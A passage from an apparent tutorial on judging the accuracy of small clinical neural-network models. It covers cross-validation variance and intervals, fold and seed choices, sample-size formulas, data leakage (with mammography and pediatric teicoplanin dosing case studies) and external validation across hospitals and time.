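The textbook formula ignores the way cross-validation reuses patients. One network judges everyone in a fold, so a poor network affects 20 answers at once. Any two of the five networks also share 60 of their 80 training patients, so an unusual patient can push four networks in the same direction. Bates and colleagues write out the variance that results. In terms of correlations, it is

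$$\frac{v}{n}\left[1+\left(\frac{n}{k}-1\right)\rho_{1}+\left(n-\frac{n}{k}\right)\rho_{2}\right],$$

where $v$ is the variance of a single patient's error, $k$ is the number of folds, $\rho_1$ is the correlation between the errors of two patients in the same fold, and $\rho_2$ is the correlation for two patients in different folds. The textbook formula sets both correlations to zero. With 100 patients and five folds, the bracket is $1+19\rho_1+80\rho_2$. If both correlations are just 0.01, it equals 1.99, and the variance has doubled.

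A correlation of 0.01 is too small to detect reliably in 100 answers. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimate of the variance of cross-validated accuracy from a single run of cross-validation can be unbiased in general.

Bates and colleagues simulated datasets of 90 cases with 1,000 inputs, only four of which mattered. The usual confidence intervals, meant to miss the true error 10% of the time, missed it 31% of the time and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. With 100 cases and 20 inputs, the miss rate was between 12% and 18%, and it hardly mattered whether the intervals were judged against the final model's error or the average error. Across benchmark datasets, Roth found that intervals contained the true error only 55% of the time.

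Widening the running example's accuracy interval by a factor of 1.6 would make it about 79% to 98%. That factor comes from an unfavorable setting, and the right factor for a network with eight inputs and 201 weights is unknown.

Bates and colleagues also offer a correction, which repeatedly holds out a fold, cross-validates on the remaining patients, and compares that estimate with the score on the held-out fold. In the simulations with 20 inputs, it lowered the miss rate to between 5% and 8% and widened the intervals by 23% to 47%. It requires thousands of refits, which is practical for a small network. They call it nested cross-validation, a name that more often means repeating the tuning inside each training part.

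Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, simulated two classes of cases, trained a linear classifier with a true accuracy of about 75%, and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. He did this 1,000 times for each sample size. The table gives the range that contained 90% of the differences between the two accuracies.

| Cases | Leave-one-out | 50 random splits, 20% held out |
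|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18.9 points | ±15.3 points |
| 100 | ±10.3 points | ±8.1 points |
| 300 | ±5.9 points | ±4.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 points | ±2.1 points |

At 100 cases, the binomial (coin-toss) formula alone would give about ±7 points. Varoquaux also tried the best possible classifier, which needed no training, and the discrepancies were very similar. Most of the uncertainty in this simulation therefore came from having few test cases, with less from unstable training. For the same number of cases, an accuracy of 90% can be estimated more precisely than one of 75%. Scaling the figures for 100 cases by the binomial formula gives about ±6 to 7 points for the running example.

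### The spread across folds is not an error bar

Many studies report results such as "90% ± 8%", where the second number is the standard deviation of the fold accuracies. In the running example, this standard deviation is 7.9 points. As in the leukoplakia study, most of this spread arises because the folds are small. The standard deviation is therefore larger than the standard error of the accuracy across all 100 patients.

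Dividing the spread of the fold scores by the square root of the number of folds gives a more reasonable-looking 3.5 points, which happens to be close to the coin-toss value of 3.0, but the calculation assumes that the folds are independent, which they are not. Repeating the cross-validation ten times produces 50 fold scores. With the same spread, the calculated standard error falls to 1.1 points, although no patients have been added. In Varoquaux's simulation with 100 cases and 50 random splits, error bars calculated this way were ±2.0 points, when the real range was ±8.1.

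Pooling the repeats makes the same mistake. If ten repeats gave 900 correct answers out of 1,000, the Wilson formula would give an interval of 88% to 92%, but the right $n$ is still 100. Baygin and colleagues make a similar point about repeated measurements. If the model is meant for new people, 600 stretches of brain recording from 30 people still count as 30 independent units.

### Compared with a single split

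Despite these limitations, cross-validation is better than the usual alternative, a single split into training and test sets. If the hospital trained one network on 80 patients and tested it on the other 20, the accuracy estimate would have a standard error of 6.7 points if the true accuracy were 90%. Cross-validation tests all 100 patients in turn, which reduces the standard error to about 3 points before allowing for the correlations.

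Eve and colleagues measured this advantage as a "sample gain", the number of times larger the test group of a single split would have to be to give an equally steady score. Each split held out 20% of the cases. For an MLP with one hidden layer of 32 units, trained on 1,000 simulated cases to predict a number, the gain was 6.8 with 20 random splits and about 10 with 200. For ridge regression, a simple linear method, the gain levelled off near 5.

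A gain of 5 is expected from testing every case instead of a fifth of them. The MLP's gain is larger because its errors depend partly on the training run, and averaging many runs reduces that variation. Small samples also benefited. With only 24 tumour images for training and six for testing, the gain after 20 splits was between 8 and 21, though with wide margins of error.

Varoquaux is an author of both papers, and their findings are compatible. Cross-validation is much steadier than a single split, but with 100 patients its estimate is still uncertain by several points. The sample gain measures how closely the average score matches the average true performance of the networks trained during cross-validation, so it does not count differences in quality between those networks. These differences matter because the hospital will use only one network and cannot average over them.

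More splits also do little to prove that one network is better than another. Eve and colleagues compared pairs of image networks using a t-test corrected for overlapping training data. In 14 comparisons, a very large separate test set showed a real difference. For nine of these, the corrected test with 20 splits did not detect the difference in any of 50 runs. Cross-validation often ranked the two networks correctly, but a single run could rarely show that the ranking was not due to chance.

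### How many folds, and how many repeats

With 100 patients, each training group contains 80 patients with five folds, 90 with ten and 99 with leave-one-out. The larger training groups make the accuracy estimate less pessimistic. Researchers have traditionally worried that more folds also make the estimate more variable, and Baygin and colleagues still list high variance as a risk of leave-one-out.

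O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, come to a different conclusion. Their theory separates a patient's two roles, as someone the analyst tests a network on and as someone who helps to train the other networks. For k-fold cross-validation, the main part of the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2+2\gamma}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma_V^2$ reflects how much results vary from one tested patient to another, $\sigma_T^2$ how much individual training patients shift the networks' expected performance, and $\gamma$ how much the two effects vary together. The formula does not include the number of folds. K-fold cross-validation tests every patient equally often and trains on every patient equally often, so no patient gets extra weight by chance. Random splits lack this balance and have a larger variance for the same amount of training data, unless the analyst draws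 very many of them. Under further conditions, leave-one-out has the smallest variance of all k-fold schemes.

The formula also helps explain why textbook intervals, which include only $\sigma_V^2$, can fail. The other two terms vanish if the score is the same smooth loss that training minimizes, but they may not vanish for accuracy, because the network is trained to minimize cross-entropy.

These results apply to large samples and to models whose predictions do not depend too heavily on particular combinations of patients. A small network trained with early stopping may not be such a model. The theory also averages over the random starting weights or holds them fixed, so it leaves out the variation they cause.

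More folds can make the AUC estimate noisier. If the analyst calculates the AUC within each fold and averages the results, as Forman and Scholz recommend, only pairs of patients in the same fold count. In the running example, five folds use 320 of the 1,600 possible pairs, ten use 160 and 20 use 80. O'Connell and Speiser show that the resulting noise grows with the number of folds. They point to a variant that pairs up folds so that the same model scores both patients in every pair.

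For accuracy in the running example, ten folds seem slightly better than five. With ten, each network trains on 90 patients, and every fold still has two patients who needed the reduced dose and eight who did not. For the AUC, five folds are safer. The number of folds matters much less than the number of patients.

Repeating the whole procedure with new random folds takes little computation for a small network and is worth doing. Averaging the repeats reduces the effect of any one split, and the differences between them show how much the accuracy depends on the split. If ten repeats gave accuracies from 86% to 93%, a single reported figure of 93% would deserve suspicion. Eve and colleagues recommend repeated splitting along with stratification, which takes almost no extra work. But the repeats all use the same 100 patients, so close agreement among them does not mean that another 100 patients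 would give the same accuracy.

### Random starting weights and individual patients

Two networks trained on the same patients will differ if they start from different random weights. Software sets these weights, and makes other random choices, using a number called the seed. To estimate the effect of this randomness, Eve and colleagues trained a small MLP 20 times on the same 100 simulated cases. Differences between training runs made up 55% of the noise in a single test score, and the choice of cases accounted for the rest. Drawing a new split for each of the 20 runs, instead of keeping one split and changing only the seed, cut the standard deviation of the average score by a factor of 1.7. Changing the seed alone is therefore a poor substitute for changing the folds. Analysts should also report the average score over seeds, because reporting the best one introduces bias.

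The choice of network size can be just as unstable. Kärkkäinen used stratified ten-fold cross-validation to choose the number of hidden units, up to a maximum of 12. Two runs with the same setup gave seven and 12 units, with almost the same error rate. This was a single dataset, but whenever scores are noisy and several sizes work about equally well, the size selected depends on chance.

Such differences may not matter for the average accuracy, but they can matter for an individual patient. Two networks that each make ten errors in 100 patients have the same accuracy but can disagree about as many as 20 patients. The recommended dose for each of those 20 would depend on which network the hospital happened to keep.

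Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, define prediction stability as how much one person's estimated probability differs between models built on different samples of the same size. A rough calculation shows why small samples give poor stability. Suppose a network gives a patient a 0.60 probability of needing the reduced dose, and only ten of the training patients closely resemble that patient. If six of those ten needed the reduced dose, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from 0.31 to 0.83, well below and well above the 0.5 cut-off. Data from less similar patients can make the estimate somewhat more precise, but using them relies on the assumption that those patients follow the same pattern.

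The hospital can use its existing data to check how stable the network's predictions are. It would draw 100 patients at random from its own 100, allowing repeats, train a new network on them, and repeat this a few hundred times. Each patient would then have a few hundred predicted probabilities, and a wide range is a reason not to rely on any one of them. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduces the variation that comes from random starting weights. The hospital would then have to cross-validate the averaged model, because that is the one it would use.

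### How many patients a development study needs

Riley and colleagues have developed the most widely used methods for choosing the sample size of a development study. Their formulas are for regression models. One of them limits overfitting, which makes predicted probabilities too extreme:

$$n=\frac{P}{(S-1)\,\ln\!\left(1-R^2/S\right)}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of predictor coefficients, $R^2$ is the Cox–Snell measure of how well the predictors explain the outcome, and $S$ is the shrinkage factor. The usual target of $S = 0.9$ means the predictors' effects should need shrinking by no more than 10%.

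With a prevalence of 20%, the largest possible value of this $R^2$ is 0.63. Martin and colleagues cautiously assume in their simulations that a model achieves 15% of the maximum. For a logistic regression with the running example's eight inputs, the formula then gives a required sample size of about 720 patients. If the inputs were much more informative and the model reached half of the maximum, the required size would be about 185. Another criterion, estimating the overall share of positive patients to within 5 percentage points, requires about 246 patients at this prevalence. Under either assumption, 100 patients are too few even for logistic regression, which is simpler than a neural network.

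The formula does not carry over to the network by replacing eight coefficients with 201 weights. That would give about 18,000 patients, but early stopping and similar techniques keep the weights from acting as 201 free coefficients. Riley and colleagues have a more general method that works for any kind of model, based on simulation:

1. Create a large artificial population that resembles the intended patients.
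2. Draw a development sample of the planned size and build the model exactly as planned, including any tuning.
3. Measure the model's performance in the whole artificial population.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, perhaps 1,000 times, and see how often the model is good enough.
5. If it fails too often, increase the planned size and start again.

Each repeat produces a new model, so the simulation also shows how much the prediction for each artificial patient varies. The results are only as reliable as the artificial population is realistic, and whoever builds that population must guess in advance how strongly the inputs relate to the right dose.

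Missing data raise the requirement further. Martin and colleagues simulated 240 scenarios with ten predictors, in which 10% to 60% of patients had at least one missing value. Models built on samples that met the usual minimum often overfitted more than the target allowed. In some scenarios, they needed up to twice the minimum sample size to match models built on complete data. Hospital records usually have gaps, so a dosing study that relies on them should plan for more patients than the standard formula gives.

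## How information about held-out patients leaks into the model

Cross-validation gives a fair score only if the held-out patients are new to the network. In the running example, no network trained on the patients it was tested on, but information about those patients could still have reached it in other ways. Leakage occurs when information that comes from the held-out patients, or that would be unavailable in real use, reaches the model or influences the choice of model. It is common. Roth cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that by mid-2024 listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

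Whether an input counts as leakage depends on how the hospital will use the model. Baygin and colleagues define leakage by when the model makes its prediction and which patients it is meant for, and they reject any universal list of forbidden variables. A kidney test from the second day of treatment is a fair input for a model that adjusts the dose on day three, but it is leakage in a model that sets the first dose.

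### Choosing the inputs on all the patients

Suppose the hospital had measured 1,000 blood markers instead of eight characteristics, none of them related to the dose. With 100 patients, the markers' correlations with the recorded class would still vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The ten strongest markers would therefore have correlations of roughly 0.26 or more, positive or negative, by chance.

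If the analyst picks those ten markers using all 100 patients and then runs cross-validation, the chance pattern also appears in the held-out patients, because the analyst used their classes to pick the markers. The network learns the pattern from 80 patients and the pattern seems to hold in the other 20, but it would disappear in new patients. The analyst can prevent this by picking the markers again in every round, using only the training folds. Baygin and colleagues built a teaching example with 10,000 meaningless features and 60 random labels. Selecting features on all the data gave 93.3% accuracy, while selecting them using only the training folds gave 51.7%.

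Leakage inflates measured performance more when there are more candidate features per patient. Roth measured an average gain in AUC (the ranking measure) of 0.001 on 72 datasets with fewer features than rows. On 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, the average gain was 0.018, and it reached 0.10 on some datasets with about as many features as rows.

A medical imaging dataset can have far more features than patients. *Hybrid Metaheuristic Feature Selection for Breast Cancer Detection in Digital Mammography* (Alshreef and Kariri, 2026) uses 98 breast masses, half of them malignant, with 1,074 features each. A search algorithm selected about 102 of these features as input to an MLP with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units. Alshreef and Kariri ran five-fold stratified cross-validation in two ways, once with features selected on all 98 cases and once with the selection repeated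 inside the training folds.

| | Selection on all cases | Selection inside the training folds |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (95% interval) | 0.726 (0.594 to 0.858) | 0.683 (0.549 to 0.817) |
| Accuracy | 65.1% | 61.1% |
| Sensitivity | 65.8% | 59.8% |
| Specificity | 65.1% | 63.1% |

Alshreef and Kariri call the difference of 0.043 in AUC a "leakage gap". Leakage would produce a difference in this direction, but each interval extends about 0.13 either side of its estimate, so a single comparison on 98 cases gives little information about the gap's true size. Their earlier pilot study, with selection on all cases, reported an AUC of 0.858 from 22 cases.

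The researchers also tested the approach on 25 cases from another collection, 10 of them malignant. The AUC was 0.500, with an interval from 0.304 to 0.696, and the network classified every case as malignant. Leakage is not the obvious explanation, because the training images were digitized films while the new ones came from digital machines, and the paper does not make clear which version of the network produced the external result. Keeping feature selection inside the folds made the internal estimate less biased, but it could not show how well the network would perform on a different kind of image.

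### Keeping the best score

Most analysts try several configurations of a network, such as different sizes or learning settings, and keep the one with the highest cross-validated score. If they report that score as the network's accuracy, they have used the held-out patients both to choose the network and to evaluate it.

Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, give a short proof that this is too optimistic on average. If $m_1,\dots,m_C$ are the measured accuracies of $C$ configurations and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_C$ are their true averages, then

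$$E[\max(m_1,\dots,m_C)] \ge \max(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_C).$$

Choosing the configuration with the highest measured score favours those that scored well by luck. Suppose ten configurations all have a true accuracy of 90%, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, as with 100 patients. If the scores varied independently, the best of the ten would average about 94.6%. In practice the overestimate is smaller, because networks tested on the same patients tend to misclassify the same ones.

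In simulations with 20 to 1,000 cases and 50 to 2,000 configurations, Tsamardinos and colleagues found that the best score overstated the true accuracy by as much as 17 percentage points. The excess was largest in the smallest samples and shrank towards zero as sample size grew. They also cite earlier work on real datasets in which the AUC was often 0.05 to 0.10 too high with fewer than 100 cases. Training on only part of the data tends to lower the score, but with few patients and many configurations the score is usually still too high.

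Information about held-out patients also leaks in if an analyst trains a network from ten different seeds and reports the best one, or stops training when accuracy on the test fold peaks. Such choices may account for part of the leukoplakia network's score, since its developers tuned it for best performance. The HER2 study avoided the leak from early stopping by using some of each round's training patients to choose the stopping point.

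### Copying patients before the split

When one class is rare, analysts often oversample it, repeating its patients until the classes are equally common. Suppose the analyst in the running example includes each of the 20 reduced-dose patients four times, so that both classes have 80 rows, and then randomly splits the rows into five folds. More than 99% of the held-out reduced-dose rows would have an identical copy in the training data. A network that had merely memorized its training patients would therefore have a measured sensitivity near 100%.

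The analyst should split the patients first and duplicate only those in the training folds, as the leukoplakia researchers did. Creating artificial patients does not avoid the problem. SMOTE, a popular method, generates new cases that lie between two real ones, and Roth found that it inflated scores on 777 unbalanced datasets about as much as copying did.

### How much each leak adds

Roth's benchmark study can be used to compare the leaks. On each of 2,047 public datasets, Roth ran five-fold stratified cross-validation correctly, then repeated it on the same folds with one deliberate leak. The models were mainly logistic regressions and random forests, which combine many decision trees.

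Scaling the inputs with averages calculated on all the data, which textbooks warn against, changed the AUC by at most 0.005. This small effect makes sense, since an average age taken over 100 patients differs little from one taken over 80 and contains no information about anyone's dose. Preprocessing that uses the outcome can have a larger effect. One such step replaces each category with its average outcome, for example a patient's ward with the share of that ward's patients who needed a reduced dose. This added 0.021 to the AUC when Roth calculated the averages on all the data.

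Choosing the best of ten configurations on the test data added about 0.040 to the AUC, which rose on 92% of the datasets. Keeping the best of ten seeds added about 0.045, and using the test data to decide when to stop training added 0.008. The figure for seeds is uncertain because, in a separate experiment, keeping the best of ten added only 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed.

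Roth also drew random subsets of different sizes from the larger datasets. The table shows the average increase in AUC.

| Leak | 50 rows | 100 rows | 500 rows | 2,000 rows | 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling on all data | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Configuration chosen on test data | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Best of ten seeds | 0.137 | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.005 |
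| Oversampling | 0.247 | 0.212 | 0.109 | 0.069 | not reported |

At 100 rows, choosing a configuration or a seed by its score on the test data inflated the AUC by roughly 0.1. The effect of choosing a seed almost vanished in large datasets, as expected if it is pure luck. The effect of choosing a configuration persisted, because Roth compared the chosen configuration with one not chosen for its test score, and in large datasets the chosen one usually is better. Roth estimates that real differences between models account for about 90% of the increase at 10,000 rows. At 200 rows or fewer, nearly all of the increase was luck, assuming that seeds do not differ in true quality. The oversampling figures need more caution, because one passage of the paper describes copying before the split and another says that the copies did not cross the split.

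The averages of 0.040 and 0.045 probably understate the risk for a small clinical study. The datasets had a median of 1,901 rows and 18 features, and most were clean public benchmarks. Roth tested no neural networks and says the collection does not represent medical records. Random starting weights give an analyst more chances to pick a lucky run with a neural network than with logistic regression, and hospital data have missing values and repeat visits that these benchmarks mostly lack. The finding that scaling outside the folds is harmless may not carry over either. Roth advises against relaxing preprocessing rules in clinical work without first checking the effect there, and keeping the scaling inside the folds takes almost no extra effort.

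### Several records from the same patient

Hospital datasets often contain several records per patient. If the analyst splits the data by record instead of by patient, the same patient can end up in both the training and the test data. The tutorial *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* calls this record-wise splitting, as opposed to subject-wise splitting, which keeps each patient's records together.

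When record-wise splitting puts the same patient's records in both the training and test sets, a flexible model can do well by recognizing the patient. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that the test data should relate to the training data in the same way as data from the patients the model will be used on. For a model meant for new patients, that requires subject-wise splitting. In a reply, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Little doubts that subject-wise splitting fully solves the problem. Neither position makes a record-wise score a fair estimate of performance on new patients.

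A study of teicoplanin dosing shows how several leaks can occur together. Teicoplanin is an antibiotic whose blood level varies widely between children on the same dose. In *Development of a real-world, therapeutic drug monitoring–informed model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 595 dosing records from 257 children in intensive care at a hospital in Guangzhou. Their model was trained to predict the daily dose that clinicians gave.

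1. From 96 candidate variables, the researchers dropped those with many missing values or very few positive cases, which left 52.
2. They tested each of the 52 for an association with the dose and kept 30.
3. They filled in missing values with a random forest, then added variables one at a time until predictions stopped improving. This left ten, including weight, height, age and the trough level, which is the drug's concentration in the blood just before the next dose.
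4. Only then did they split the data at random, by record, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
5. They tuned nine algorithms, including an MLP, by ten-fold cross-validation on the training records.
6. They chose as the final model the algorithm that did best on the test records.

TabNet, a neural network designed for tables of data, performed best. Its R², the share of the variation in dose that the model explains, was 0.66 in cross-validation and 0.82 on the test set. Its average error on the test set was 40 mg a day, compared with a median dose of 200 mg. Of the 119 test predictions, 97 were within 30% of the dose given.

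Wang and colleagues used the test records' doses to screen variables, let records from the same child appear in both the training and test sets, and used the test set to choose the algorithm. That choice may have done little harm, since TabNet also had the best cross-validation scores and would have been chosen anyway. The gap between 0.66 in cross-validation and 0.82 on the test set therefore remains largely unexplained. The final model had slightly more training data, but a test set of 119 records can also be easier than average by chance, so 0.66 is the safer figure. Even 0.66 is probably too high for new children, because the cross-validation also split the data by record rather than by child.

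Records from the same child are not independent, although the researchers treat them that way because each one marks a separate dose decision, based on the child's condition, blood results and other medicines at the time. The records do differ in these ways, but a child's weight and height hardly change between two blood tests, and these two inputs account for 40% of TabNet's measured feature importance. A training record with a child's exact weight, height and dose is a strong hint about the dose in that child's other records. If a child has two records and one is in the test set, the other has about an 80% chance of being in the training set. With three records, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set rises to about 96%.

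The defence would make more sense for a model that adjusts doses for children whose earlier records were in its training data. Baygin and colleagues accept such personalized models, but the test records would then have to be later than the training records, and a random split does not ensure this. Wang and colleagues built an online tool for doctors and pharmacists, who will mostly use it for children whose records were not in the training data.

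The repeated records also mean that the study has less information than 595 suggests. Baygin and colleagues give an approximate formula for the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1+(\bar m-1)\rho},$$

where $N$ is the number of records, $\bar m$ the average number per patient and $\rho$ the correlation between records of the same patient. With 2.3 records per child and an assumed correlation of 0.6, the 595 records are worth about 333 independent ones.

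Wang and colleagues also ran a sensitivity analysis in which they repeated the preprocessing inside each fold, using only the training data. The R² was 0.85, slightly higher than the original 0.82. This is fair evidence that screening the variables on all the data did not inflate the result much, which is plausible with several records for every candidate variable. But the analysis, as they describe it, did not keep each child's records together, so it does not address the more serious leak. They acknowledge both leaks in their limitations and say they will split by patient in future. They call the overestimate from repeated records "slight" but do not measure it, which they could have done by rerunning the analysis with the same 595 records split by child.

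### Predictors recorded after the decision

Information can also leak into a model through an input that did not yet exist when the doctor had to decide. Suppose one of the eight characteristics in the running example is a drug level measured after the doctor chose the dose. Patients on a reduced dose would tend to have lower levels, so the network could infer the dose from the level. It would score well in every fold but be useless to a doctor choosing a dose, because the level would not yet have been measured.

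The trough level in the teicoplanin study may have leaked the recorded dose into the model. In the model, higher levels went with higher doses. Wang and colleagues say this is because doctors raised the dose when levels were too low, but that would link low levels with high doses. The pattern they found would be expected if some levels were measured while the child was on the recorded dose, and so reflected it. It could also arise without leakage, because a child already on a high dose has a high level and often stays on that dose. The dates of each measurement and dose change would show whether levels were measured on the recorded dose.

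No way of splitting patients reveals this kind of leak, because the faulty input is in both the training and test data. Baygin and colleagues also recommend shuffling the classes at random and rerunning the whole analysis, but this does not reveal the leak either. The check works well when features were selected on all the data or patients were copied before the split, because those leaks keep the score above chance when it should fall to chance. But shuffling the classes also breaks the link between the dose and its after-effects, so a model with a faulty input would pass. To find the leak, the analyst has to compare the time each input was measured with the time of the decision.

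### Nested cross-validation that keeps patients together

Nested cross-validation prevents leaks from selection by repeating every choice inside each training part. If the analyst also keeps all of a patient's records in the same fold and balances the classes across folds, it prevents leaks from repeated records too. The procedure with five outer and four inner folds is as follows.

1. Group all the records by patient. Give each patient one class for balancing, such as whether they ever needed a reduced dose.
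2. Deal the patients into five outer folds with class proportions as equal as possible, never separating one patient's records.
3. Put one outer fold aside, and deal the remaining patients into four inner folds in the same way.
4. For each configuration, hold out each inner fold in turn. Run the whole analysis on the other three, including filling gaps, scaling, choosing inputs, oversampling and training, and score the result on the held-out inner fold.
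5. Take the configuration with the best average inner score, rerun the analysis with it on all the patients outside the outer fold, and predict the outer fold once.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other outer folds, and compare all the outer predictions with the recorded classes.
7. To build the model for use, choose a configuration by ordinary cross-validation on all the patients and train it on everyone. The score from step 6 is the estimate of its performance.

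The inner folds must also keep each patient's data together. Otherwise, as Baygin and colleagues point out, the inner loop may favour configurations that are good at recognizing individual patients. The outer score would still be unbiased, but the hospital might end up with a worse model.

With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $C$ configurations, steps 3 to 6 require $K_o(K_iC+1)$ model fits. If the hospital compares six configurations using five outer and four inner folds, that is 5 × (4 × 6 + 1) = 125 fits. Step 7, with five folds, adds 5 × 6 + 1 = 31, for a total of 156. Ordinary cross-validation with tuning would need only those 31. The extra computing is trivial for a network with 201 weights, but large searches require many more fits. Baygin and colleagues calculate that trying every combination of five settings with four values each, with ten outer and five inner folds, takes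 51,210 fits. Trying 100 random combinations takes 5,010.

Baygin and colleagues list higher variance as a drawback of nesting but do not quantify it. This drawback matters more in a small study. In the running example, each inner loop has only 80 patients, 16 of whom needed the reduced dose. If two configurations disagree about eight of the 80, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so chance will often determine which one is selected. The selected configuration may then differ between outer folds, and the final score averages over all of them. In the mammography study, nesting seems to have added little variance, since the standard deviation of the AUC across folds was 0.108 with nesting and 0.106 without.

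A hospital with 100 patients can avoid most of this leakage by making fewer choices. If the analyst fixes the inputs, network size and training settings before looking at the data, no model selection is needed and ordinary cross-validation is enough, provided that each patient's records stay in the same fold and every preprocessing step stays inside the training folds. A modest network fixed in advance may also be more credible than the best of many networks tried.

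### Correcting the best score without nesting

Tsamardinos and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation to remove the optimistic bias caused by picking the best configuration. The analyst runs ordinary cross-validation, saves every configuration's held-out prediction for every patient in a table, and then works only with that table.

1. Draw as many patients as there are in the study, at random and allowing repeats. On average this leaves out about 37% of them.
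2. Find the configuration with the best score on the patients drawn.
3. Score that configuration on the patients left out.
4. Repeat several hundred times and average the scores from step 3.

Each repeat imitates choosing the best model on one group of patients and testing it on another, without training a new network. In the simulations, the estimates were slightly pessimistic. On average, they were 1.3 percentage points further from the true accuracy than those from nested cross-validation, and 3.4 points further in the worst case, with 20 patients. The spread of the repeated scores also gives a confidence interval, which tended to be too wide in small samples. According to the abstract, the method has a smaller variance than nested cross-validation, but the reported experiments compare only the bias of the two methods and the quality of the chosen models.

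An earlier correction by Tibshirani and Tibshirani takes just as little computation but is less reliable. Its estimate always lies between the observed error rate and twice that rate. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that, with one patient per fold, it can therefore turn an error rate of 70% into 140%.

Both corrections deal only with the choice among configurations. If the analyst selected the inputs using all the patients, or let one child's records fall into different folds, the held-out predictions are already too accurate, and resampling them does not remove the error.

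## Whether the accuracy holds in other hospitals and later years

Suppose the hospital in the running example had prevented every leak, studied thousands of patients instead of 100, and still found an accuracy of 90%. That figure would be a reliable estimate for its own future patients as long as its patients and routines stayed the same, but a much weaker guide to other hospitals. All the folds come from one hospital, so the training and held-out patients share any local peculiarities, and a network that relies on those peculiarities does well in every round.

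Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a neural network for detecting hip fractures in X-rays. On a random test set from the same hospitals, its AUC (the ranking measure) was 0.78. When researchers matched patients on age, sex, body mass index, recent falls and pain, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital details, such as the scanner model and the urgency of the X-ray order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the network's apparent skill therefore came from information about the patient and the hospital's routines, not from the bone. The random split did not reveal this because the training and test sets shared the same scanners and routines.

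### Why performance drops

A different mix of patients can lower a score even if the model is as good as before. Accuracy changes with prevalence, as the earlier calculations showed, and the AUC falls when patients are more alike. In a clinic that treats only frail people over 80, age hardly varies, so a network that relies on age distinguishes less well between patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The models' median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in patients from clinical trials, who tend to resemble one another. Adjusting for the difference in patients raised the second figure to 0.68, so patient mix explained about a third of the drop.

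Measurement also differs between hospitals. In another of their examples, 40 clinicians examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, and the share of patients each clinician recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20%. Clinicians with high rates had asked about it more thoroughly. Such differences could matter a great deal for a dosing model that uses a patient's other medicines as inputs.

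Even a small shift in a laboratory's readings can change the recommended dose. In the earlier example, the hidden unit's output was 1.9 for a patient whose kidney function was one standard deviation below average. If another laboratory's readings run half a standard deviation higher, the same patient's input is −0.5 instead of −1.0, and the hidden unit's output falls to 1.3. Suppose the output unit gives this hidden unit a weight of 1 and its sum was 0.4, a probability of 0.60. The sum is now −0.2 and the probability 0.45, so the network recommends the standard dose even though the patient's kidney function is the same. More careful measurement at the new hospital can also lead to wrong recommendations, because training fitted the network's weights to less careful measurements.

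Treatment habits affect a model through inputs that reflect doctors' decisions. One model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, used antibiotic treatment as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis. This input means something different at hospitals where doctors order antibiotics earlier or for other reasons. Habits can also affect the recorded classes. If doctors at the first hospital reduce the dose for everyone over 75, the network will learn that rule, and its predictions will differ from the records of a hospital without it.

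All of these things also change over time. Van Calster and colleagues describe models for kidney injury, including neural networks, that researchers built on 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals and tested on patients up to 2012. The AUC stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as kidney injury became less common. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted further. In a study of 317,292 operations between 2001 and 2011, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% at the start, when the real rate was 4.1%, and 7.6% by the end, when the real rate was 2.8%. A successful model can also cause its own drift, because if doctors act on its warnings and prevent the harm, later records will make the warnings look exaggerated.

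Finally, some drops in accuracy have little to do with the new hospital. If leakage inflated the cross-validated score, the score will be lower in the first test without leakage, wherever that test takes place.

### What each kind of test can support

Researchers use the word "validation" for several designs, which support different claims.

| Design | Who the test patients are | Claim it can support |
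|---|---|---|
| Random held-out split | Patients from the same hospital and years | The model works for patients drawn like the sample |
| Temporal validation | Later patients from the same hospital | The finished model still worked there at the later date |
| Validation at another site | Patients from a hospital that contributed no training data | The finished model worked at that hospital at that time |
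| Leave-one-hospital-out validation | Each hospital in turn, using a model trained on the others | This way of building models tends to carry over to similar hospitals |

A random split is internal validation, however large the held-out group. Temporal validation counts as external under the usual definition, but some reviewers use a stricter one. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* (2026), a review of seven models for infections in dialysis patients, reports that 14% had external validation under its own definition and 43% under a broader one.

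Leave-one-hospital-out validation works like k-fold cross-validation with hospitals as the folds. With six hospitals, the analyst trains a model on five and tests it on the sixth, rotating until each hospital has been the test hospital once. Like ordinary cross-validation, this does not test the final model, which is trained on all six. It does show how much results vary between hospitals, which a test at one outside hospital cannot do.

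A model's accuracy can vary widely between groups of patients. Van Calster and colleagues report on a model that predicts death from COVID-19, which researchers tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range expected for the AUC in a new group, ran from 0.63 to 0.87.

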